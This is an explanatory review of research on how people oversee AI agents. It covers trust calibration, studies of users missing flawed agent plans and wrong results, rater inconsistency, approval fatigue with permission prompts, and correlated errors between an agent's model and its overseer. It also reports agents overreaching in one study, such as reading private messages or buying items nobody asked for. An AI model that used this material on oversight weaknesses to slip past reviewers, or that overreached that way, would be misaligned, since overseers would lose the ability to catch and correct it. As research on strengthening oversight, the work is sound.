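The most obvious way for a driver who wrongly trusts a car to learn its limits is to watch when it succeeds and when it fails. People can learn this way if the failures are frequent and follow a simple rule. But with today's software agents, people often can't tell good work from bad, even when asked to check it.

### Learning where an AI system fails

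Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, paid online workers to play a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended the label "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept it or press a Compute button, which always supplied the right label. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and Compute earned nothing. The labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn Marvin's "error boundary", the rule that separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

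With practice, the average worker's choices came closer to those of someone who knew the boundary, but learning could be uneven. In one case, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The worker first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then on small blue ones after losing money on them. After one more mistake on a red circle, the worker finally distrusted Marvin on all small circles. Workers earned more when a single combination of features described Marvin's errors than when it took two, and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Errors that followed no clean rule were also harder to learn.

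These conditions were generous. Workers got feedback after every choice, whereas a driver who takes the wheel usually doesn't find out whether the car would have handled the situation. The analysis also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam.

What the workers had learned could also become outdated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, ran the game for 150 rounds and updated Marvin halfway through, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For another group, the update also introduced errors in cases Marvin used to get right. The first group earned more than workers whose Marvin never changed, but the second group earned less, despite Marvin's higher accuracy.

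This can happen because of the payoffs. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows the old boundary accepts 80 right recommendations, uses Compute for the other 20, and earns $3.20. If the update fixes all 20 errors and creates 15 elsewhere, a worker who doesn't notice still uses Compute for the same 20 objects but accepts 65 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns $0.20.

### Guessing from what one has seen

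Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so overseers have to generalise. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of these generalisations. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

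For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. The model predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (an average probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32).

These generalisations were often reasonable but wrong. People who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 (70B) got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed at another with almost the same wording.

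Vafa and colleagues point out that such gaps can make a more capable model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model can answer every question the first can. But someone who has seen it solve multivariable problems may well give it single-variable ones too, and it will then make more mistakes than the first model, which people use only for arithmetic.

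To compare eight language models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's actual answers. The score for one question is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers averaged this over many questions and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the score suits someone who would use the model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. GPT-4 did best at this setting, with 0.569. If α is 99, it suits someone who would use the model only when 99% sure, and here GPT-4 came last, with 0.379.

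The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes are costly. But the ranking is weak evidence for this, because the best model at that setting scored only 0.392. The beliefs in this comparison also came from the small predictive model, not directly from people. The low scores of all eight models are more worrying. Because this setting weights wrong answers so heavily, the score is close to one minus people's average belief that the model will be right on the questions it gets wrong. So people would have given each model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions it went on to get wrong.

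### What an explanation adds

An overseer often judges a particular answer or proposal after reading the agent's reasons for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such reasons help. Each of their 301 participants read answers to 40 questions, with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

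They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also measured AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' calibration error was also much larger. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

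Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not improve their judgment. Across the experiments with modified explanations, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to count as an effect.

Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration error fell and AUC rose. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, matching the wording did not make their choices more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. Knowing that an action is doubtful is enough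 to refuse it, but an overseer who has to take over must also be able to choose a better one.

### People supervising software agents

The language models in those studies are now out of date, but later experiments with software agents have found much the same problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model even then. Three of its six plans had flaws. The plan for exchanging currency, for example, put two transactions into one step, so the assistant would carry out only one of them.

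One group of 63 people could not edit the plans or intervene while the assistant worked. The paper reports the following rates for this group.

| Task | Plan | Users who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
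| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of users trusted each plan, whether it nearly always worked or never did. The trip to Japan usually failed because the assistant chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying out a correct plan. After the assistant had finished, at least 57% of these users still trusted a wrong result for that task.

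He and colleagues count a user's trust as calibrated if the user trusts a fully correct plan or distrusts one with any flaw. The average across all participants was 0.50, the same score someone would get by trusting every plan. This measure is a little harsh, because it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake even though that plan usually worked. Trust in the currency plan would be hard to defend, though.

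Other groups edited the plans, approved or changed each step, or did both, but their trust was not significantly better calibrated. Letting people edit the currency plan raised its success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but some people damaged plans that had been correct. Step-by-step control raised the success rate for the trip to Japan to about 22%, so more than three quarters of attempts still failed even though participants could check every step. Participants also found this involvement more demanding. People who were more familiar with automatic assistants had slightly worse-calibrated trust in the outcomes.

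In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its user a plan, a log of its actions and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, one of nine pizza orders ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the price comparisons, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

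The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a text with links to evidence, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website, for instance, but not that it misread the page.

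For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original, using results produced with GPT-5, half of which were wrong. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, and 72.9% were correct with the original and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements. The averages in the paper imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the new one reduced false alarms but did not help them catch more errors. Participants did find errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement than with the original, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

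With only twelve participants, the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit. Still, an overseer who misses nearly half of the wrong results is far less reliable than blocking requires, and these participants knew they were looking for errors.

### Calibrated on average

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, describes trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Reliance is the resulting behavior. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the agent can do. Too much trust leads people to use the agent where they shouldn't, and too little leads them to neglect it where it would help.

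Lee and See add two properties of trust. **Resolution** is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An overseer's trust has low resolution if they trust an agent almost equally with two tasks when it is excellent at one and poor at the other. **Specificity** is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the agent or a particular time. A driver's trust has functional specificity if they trust a car's lane keeping but not its left turns. It has temporal specificity if they trust the car less as fog comes in, or reconsider after a software update.

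An overseer's trust can match an agent's average performance without having either property. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are easy for it and 200 are hard. It succeeds at 98% of the easy tasks and 58% of the hard ones. It fails 16 easy tasks and 84 hard ones, so it succeeds at 90% of tasks overall.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and its overseer gives it a 90% chance of success on every task. The overseer's expected calibration error is zero, because their confidence always equals the agent's overall accuracy. But their AUC is 0.5 if ties count as half, so they predict which tasks the agent will complete no better than chance. Telling them the agent's overall success rate would not help, since they already know it.

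Suppose that each failure costs 50 and each handover to a person costs 10. Handing over is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 20%. The overseer estimates a 10% chance of failure on every task, so they never intervene, and the 100 failures cost 5,000. An overseer who can tell easy tasks from hard ones would hand over all 200 hard tasks, at a cost of 2,000, and accept the 16 failures on easy tasks, which cost 800. The total is 2,800, even though this overseer can't predict which hard tasks the agent would have completed.

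The second overseer's AUC is about 0.86. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had an AUC of about 0.6, much closer to the first overseer's. A competence-aware system with the first overseer would learn that hard tasks need no more supervision than easy ones.

To block infeasible actions, an overseer therefore has to reliably distinguish what the agent can do from what it can't in a particular situation. A questionnaire about how much someone trusts the agent can't show whether they can do this, and neither can comparing their average trust with the agent's average success rate.

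### Teaching people with chosen examples

People are slow to learn what an AI can do from whatever cases come up, so in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) select the cases. Their method assumes that a person who learns how the AI performs on one example will expect similar performance on similar cases. An algorithm searches for a small set of examples that would teach such a person when to rely on the AI. People work through these examples, find out how the AI did, and get help generalising from them.

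The researchers tried this with crowd workers on questions that required combining facts from several passages. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better afterwards. However, a good example does not guarantee that people will draw the right lesson, and those who do may also be better at the task.

Developers can also tell users directly how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes. This would help the overseer in the 90% example, who needs to know which tasks are hard. But developers first have to find those groups through their own testing.

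Training with chosen examples has the same limitation, because someone must already have found cases where the agent fails. Basich and colleagues rely on the overseer partly to catch what the designers did not foresee, and designers can't include unforeseen weaknesses in the training. Such training can still teach overseers about known weaknesses, and an overseer who has seen several may become better at suspecting others.

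### Showing the states that matter most

People learn little from watching an agent on an ordinary journey if almost any reasonable action would work. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead show people the situations where the agent's choice matters most. One way to find these situations is to look for a large gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all available actions.

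Suppose a car behind a parked truck expects a total cost of 5 if it stops, 6 if it edges out and 100 if it goes. The average is 37, which is 32 more than the cost of the best action. On an empty road, three possible actions might cost 1, 2 and 3, so the average is only 1 more than the best. The scenes shown to the driver would therefore include the one behind the truck, along with what the car would do there.

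In their user studies, people who saw a robot's critical states made better-informed decisions about whether to deploy it and when to take control from it. The method can also expose some mistakes in the agent's model. If a car ignores dense fog, the fog will not add any scenes to its list of critical states, and a driver who expects foggy scenes may notice that they are missing. This works only if the driver already knows that fog should matter. The list comes from the agent's own estimates, so someone who takes it as a complete list of dangers will be misled.

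### Letting the agent report its confidence

An agent can also give its overseer a prediction of its own performance. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this in an online navigation task. Participants could drive a simulated robot themselves or let it drive, switching at any time. The researchers measured trust partly by how participants divided control between themselves and the robot. Seeing the robot's prediction before the task brought participants' trust closer to its actual proficiency. It also improved their performance and slightly increased the trust they reported.

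This addresses resolution directly, since the robot can give different reports for different tasks. However, if the robot estimates its chances of success from its domain model, its reports will repeat any error in that model. In the earlier fog example, a report based on the car's model would make the driver more confident where the model is wrong.

A language model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect information the model contains about its own accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a model only for answers and recorded its internal activity. A simple linear method could predict from this activity how often the model would answer each question correctly over repeated attempts. But the pattern that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that determined how much confidence the model expressed. Adjusting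 the model's internal activity to bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy reduced the calibration error.

This is encouraging for developers, who can read and adjust the activity inside their own models. An overseer who sees only an agent's text can't do either, and has little reason to trust a statement such as "I am 95% sure" unless someone has compared such statements with results on similar tasks.

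### Warning people when their reliance looks wrong

People may ignore a reliability display that is always on. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a system that monitors what a person does and prompts them to reconsider only when their reliance on the automation seems wrong. The system treats it as over-trust when the person keeps using automation that is less likely to succeed than they are, and as under-trust when they keep working by hand even though the automation is more likely to succeed.

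In one experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could rely on its automatic inspection, which could become less reliable in certain weather, or inspect the road themselves. Simple cues significantly improved trust calibration when participants were trusting the drone too much.

Such cues add temporal specificity because they arrive when conditions change. But giving them requires knowing how reliable the automation is in the current weather and how well the person would do instead. A planner with that information could often choose the right level of autonomy itself, without having to warn the person. The cues are therefore most useful where a person has to make the decision, and least useful for failures that nobody has modelled.

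### Short tests and changing agents

All these benefits appeared in short tests. In the assembly-line game with the update, Marvin was wrong one time in five, so a worker saw about 15 errors in the first 75 rounds. If a car mishandles one left turn in a thousand, its driver has to watch about 15,000 left turns to see 15 errors. The driver may stop paying attention long before that, and none of these experiments could measure that effect.

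The tests also made people more careful than usual. Several participants in the third Magentic-UI study told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues they would put less effort into checking in everyday life, and one said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. The study's error rates may therefore be lower than those in everyday use.

Even a well-trained overseer needs retraining if an update changes which cases the agent gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues score an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then replaced them with versions trained on 5,000. The new version of one classifier, which predicted deaths in hospital, was considerably more accurate, but it failed on 60% of the cases the old version had got right, a compatibility score of 0.40.

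Developers can reduce the disruption by adding a penalty to the training objective for errors that the old version did not make. In the experiments, they could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. To apply the penalty, developers need a record of what the old version got right, which is easier to compile for a classifier than for an agent with thousands of possible actions. Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and on GPT-5 in the third. Users who had learned where the GPT-4o version made mistakes would have had to check which of those lessons still applied.

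## How consistent are people, and do standardised criteria help?

In the CAS experiments, every simulated overseer with a fixed setting gave the right signal at least 90% of the time. Few studies have measured how reliably people do this when they override a machine. Most of the recent figures come from people rating language model output. These raters have no accident to prevent and usually have time to think, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a driver would do.

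### The same person, twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better.

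These rates can be roughly converted into the probability of a correct signal, which is how the CAS papers now define consistency. Suppose a person truly prefers one answer and picks it with probability p on each occasion, independently. The two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. The strong preferences give a p of about 0.85 and the slight ones about 0.71. By the earlier formula for how many signals an agent needs, someone who is right 80% of the time would have to give about three times as many as someone who is right 90% of the time, and someone who is right 71% of the time would have to give about eight times as many.

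The 68% estimate is rough. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A change from "better" to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. Still, the researchers trusted the slight preferences so little that they left them out when testing their model.

People are more consistent when there is less to decide. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later with the order reversed. They repeated their exact rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and their ratings moved by a third of a point on average. When the two responses were identical, they gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases.

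Some answers may not express an opinion at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite 1964 survey research in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and on some issues their answers were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Answers change substantially when surveys add a "don't know" option, which supports giving overseers that option too.

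Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at how consistently annotators rated the harmfulness of similar prompts. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some close votes would flip whichever annotators were dropped, so inconsistency may not explain all of the reversals. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so collecting more ratings would not simply average it out.

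### Different people, same item

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.50) than for those on the arts (0.35).

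Other tasks gave very different results. Three annotators in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, gave exactly the same score 51% of the time and came within a point of each other 79% of the time. People choosing the better of two open-ended research proposals in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reached only 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement was much higher in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), at 0.88 to 0.89. Its three annotators used written definitions to classify what 120 software tools could do, such as deleting files or spending money.

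The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact ranking, but people seem to agree most when the question requires the least personal judgement. Deciding whether a self-driving car has waited too long at a junction requires a lot, and the two safety drivers in the CAS paper seemed to respond to different things.

### One person, a changing agent

Even a perfectly attentive person would violate the assumption of stationary feedback if their response to an action depended on how the agent had behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. After each step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats.

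Each worker trained the dog for three rounds. In the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took an unnecessary detour around them, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that detour, which was the same step from the same square in every case.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step |
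|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Workers tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Individual responses varied widely. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from the "bad" group.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain such feedback with the advantage function,

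A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of the agent's usual behaviour there. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. For a dog that usually takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1. For a dog that usually takes the best, its advantage is 2 − 3 = −1. Once a dog always takes the best route, that route's advantage is zero, which could explain why trainers stop praising it. The researchers built a learning algorithm that interprets feedback this way and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

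A CAS does not model this effect, because its feedback profile does not include the agent's recent performance. If a driver tolerates a jerky start from a car that used to stall but overrides the same start once the car usually drives smoothly, the car will average feedback given under two different standards. The feedback might become consistent once the car's behaviour stops changing, but the car keeps changing its behaviour in response to the feedback.

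It's unclear how much this matters for overrides. Someone training a dog has good reason to reward progress, but a driver about to hit a truck is unlikely to judge the car against its earlier performance. The effect seems more likely in borderline cases, where drivers take over because the car is driving slowly, roughly or inconsiderately.

### Approving nearly everything

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If "approve" were always the correct signal and this rate held in every situation, these users' consistency would be 0.97, higher than that of most of the simulated overseers. A CAS that learned from them would estimate a 3% chance of refusal. In the parked-truck simulation, the system could act unsupervised if it estimated the probability of an override at below 5%.

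Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Testing that requires harmful commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

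A rough calculation shows how little such an approval tells an agent. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. Late in a long session, when people approve 95% of dangerous commands, it lowers it only to 0.98%. A refusal raises it to about 4.4%, so most of the information comes from the rare refusals. (The calculation combines ordinary users with paid testers, so it is only an illustration.)

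Anthropic published these results to argue for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

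For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents may be less careful than they said. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". A CAS learns its feedback profile by treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, which Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems avoid.

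People also sometimes approve requests they don't think are justified. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), about 200 people chose which data a simulated assistant needed and decided what it could share. When they had correctly identified data as unnecessary, they still allowed the assistant to share it 38% of the time.

Near-universal approval also makes agreement between people hard to interpret. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for personalised answers, checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But anyone who accepted everything would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

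κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.995 − 0.995) / 0.005 = 0.

The pairs may all have been good and both annotators careful, but their agreement can't show it.

In some conditions, people do distinguish between what they should approve and what they should reject. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. In Yan's experiment, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Those who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the actions their errands required, but only 40% of those that went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages. They saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire.

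### One rule for a delivery robot

A written criterion can make overseers more consistent by settling which features count, where the threshold lies and which signal to give. Suppose a company gives the overseers of its delivery robots this rule:

*When the robot is about to enter a crosswalk without traffic lights, press Stop if a moving vehicle is less than 60 metres away, or if you can't see 60 metres along the road. Otherwise, don't touch the controls.*

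- **Features:** The distance to moving vehicles and the length of clear view count. Rain, the time of day and people waiting behind the robot do not.
- **Threshold:** The limit is 60 metres. The robot crosses a 6-metre road at 1.5 metres per second, which takes 4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time.
- **Signal:** The overseer presses Stop or does nothing. They do not steer the robot backwards or wait to see whether the car slows down.

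If the company left out the features, one overseer might stop the robot in the rain and another might not. Without the threshold, both might look at traffic, but one might stop the robot at 30 metres and the other at 90. Without the signal, one might press Stop where another would steer, and the robot would record different feedback for the same judgement. The 60-metre limit also stays the same however well the robot has been doing, which should reduce the effect MacGlashan and colleagues found.

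From the rule, the designers know which features to include in the robot's planner, so the robot doesn't have to search for them. But if the robot can measure both distances reliably, the designers could program it to apply the rule without the overseer's help. The overseer is most useful when they can see something the robot can't, which is also when their feedback will be hardest for the robot to predict.

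### What has been tested

Rubrics, written lists of criteria for judging an answer, offer the closest evidence. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people with experience in evaluating language models each judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by a language model, when guessing would have given 50%. This shows how much harm a poor rubric can do, but not how well the same people would have judged without one.

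*RubricRAG* (2026) compared judging with and without rubrics, but its judges were language models, not people. They distinguished good answers from bad ones better with rubrics that people had written for the specific question than with general rubrics or none. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examined agreement between people and machines on tasks such as essay scoring. According to Han and Kim's summary in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), examples and added context tended to increase agreement, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

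None of these comparisons shows how often people agree before and after they receive written criteria. The high agreement among Yan's annotators is encouraging, but they had definitions from the start and an easier task than most.

Yan's main experiment suggests that incomplete rules can weaken oversight. One group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. This group blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the errands, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. Some of the rule-writers were recruited in a later round, so the groups were not fully randomised.

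Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant made a request. They then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. The four categories also left out the most important feature, whether the errand required the action. Paying for the airport ride and buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for both counted as spending money.

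Takeover rules for test drivers leave similar gaps. SAE International's guidance J3018 covers road tests of prototype automated vehicles, including how to select and train the drivers who take over. For California's annual disengagement reports, companies had to report cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. This definition left the driver or the company to decide when safety "required" a takeover.

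The definition of the signal also affects what an agent learns. California's definition of a disengagement excludes braking out of courtesy to a cyclist, but Basich and colleagues would have counted it as an override. Neither the guidance nor the definition comes with a measurement of how often two drivers would take over in the same situation, with or without written criteria. So the effect of written criteria on overrides, which matters most for a CAS, remains untested.

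### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Han and Kim tested whether clearer criteria make judges more accurate or only make them agree more with each other. The judges were five language models from three providers. Their procedure found the parts of a rubric on which the models disagreed most, and one of the five models rewrote those parts. For summaries of news articles, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, and rewriting other parts of the rubric in the same way produced little of that gain. But the judges' ratings came no closer to those of human experts. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

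People may respond to clearer rules differently from language models, but the delivery-robot rule could lead every overseer to make the same mistake. If a car approaches at 80 km/h from 70 metres away, it will reach the crosswalk in about 3 seconds, before the robot has finished crossing. Every overseer who follows the rule will let the robot continue, though a nervous one might have pressed Stop without the rule.

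But a written rule makes such a mistake easier to find and correct. Suppose the company reviews its near misses. If a car was 40 metres away and the overseer did nothing, the overseer broke the rule. If it was 70 metres away, the rule was wrong, and the company can raise the limit from 60 to 100 metres on faster roads. Without a written rule, both cases would look like an overseer who failed to press Stop. The company also knows when the rule changed, so it can delete outdated feedback given to the robot about vehicles between 60 and 100 metres away. When an overseer's unwritten standard shifts, nobody knows which feedback to delete.

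Two overseers may disagree about whether a bicycle is a "moving vehicle", even if each applies their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that testing the same person twice cannot reveal this disagreement. The company would have to ask overseers how they understand the rule, or show them the same crossing and compare their responses.

Overseers also need permission to act on dangers that the rule's author didn't foresee. The company could add a second button for "other danger" and have overseers briefly note the reason. These signals will be less consistent because they depend on personal judgement, but recording them separately keeps them from making the robot's data on the 60-metre rule less consistent too. If several overseers report fast cars, the company can revise the rule before a collision.

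The case for written criteria is strong in common situations, because mistakes will show up in the records soon enough to correct them. It is much weaker for rare and severe dangers, where the first sign of a bad rule may be an accident. For those dangers, a company would do better to test its overseers on staged cases with a known right answer, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, than to rely on how often the overseers agree.

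## What happens when the assumptions fail in use?

A driver who knows that a self-driving car can't cope with dense fog can make up for a domain model that leaves fog out. Likewise, if the model includes fog, the car will hand over control even when its driver doesn't know about the problem. When only one assumption fails, there is often no accident because the other can compensate.

| | The driver knows the car can't cope with fog | The driver wrongly trusts the car in fog |
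|---|---|---|
| **The model includes fog** | The car hands over, as the driver expects. | The car still hands over, so the driver's mistake does no harm for now. |
| **The model leaves fog out** | The car tries to drive on and the driver stops it. A CAS learns from the overrides to hand over. | The car drives on and nobody stops it. The feedback gives no sign of a mistake. |

(A driver who underrates a car with a sound model wastes effort, like the driver in the earlier example who takes the wheel at every left turn.)

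Crashes happen only when a faulty model is combined with a misinformed driver, so a good safety record doesn't show that both assumptions hold. A company can record thousands of safe trips with a model that ignores fog if its test drivers always take over in time, but those trips are weak evidence of how the car would do with a customer who doesn't know about the problem. Similarly, if the model has always allowed for the car's limits, drivers who never had to learn them won't be prepared to step in if a software update introduces a fault.

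### How shared errors add up

Suppose a car's model is wrong in 5% of situations, and its overseer fails to recognise trouble in 10%. In 1,000 situations, the model is wrong in 50. If the overseer's errors are independent of the model's, the overseer misses 5 of those 50.

Now suppose the overseer learned about the car from the same tests that the designers used to build the model. If nobody tested the car in fog, both the model and the overseer's training leave out fog. The overseer may still misjudge one situation in ten, or 100 in 1,000, but these now include all 50 in which the model is wrong. The number of unguarded situations rises from 5 to 50, although neither error rate has changed.

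In general,

P(unguarded) = P(model wrong) × P(overseer misses it, given that the model is wrong).

The second factor is 0.1 if the errors are independent and 1 if the overseer misses every case the model gets wrong. Even a slight overlap matters. If p and q are the two error rates and φ is the correlation between the errors, the probability of an unguarded situation is

pq + φ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

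With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, a correlation of 0.1 raises the number of unguarded situations from 5 in 1,000 to between 11 and 12.

To measure how much protection its overseers provide, a company has to test them on cases the model gets wrong. But it can only stage the failures it knows about, and it has probably corrected the model for many of those. An overseer who catches nine in ten of the staged failures might still miss all the unknown ones.

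Adding a second overseer doesn't help when both overseers' errors come from the same false belief. The double check under verified autonomy has the same limit. A second overseer is more useful against lapses of attention, because two people are less likely to have them at the same moment.

### An operator who wasn't watching

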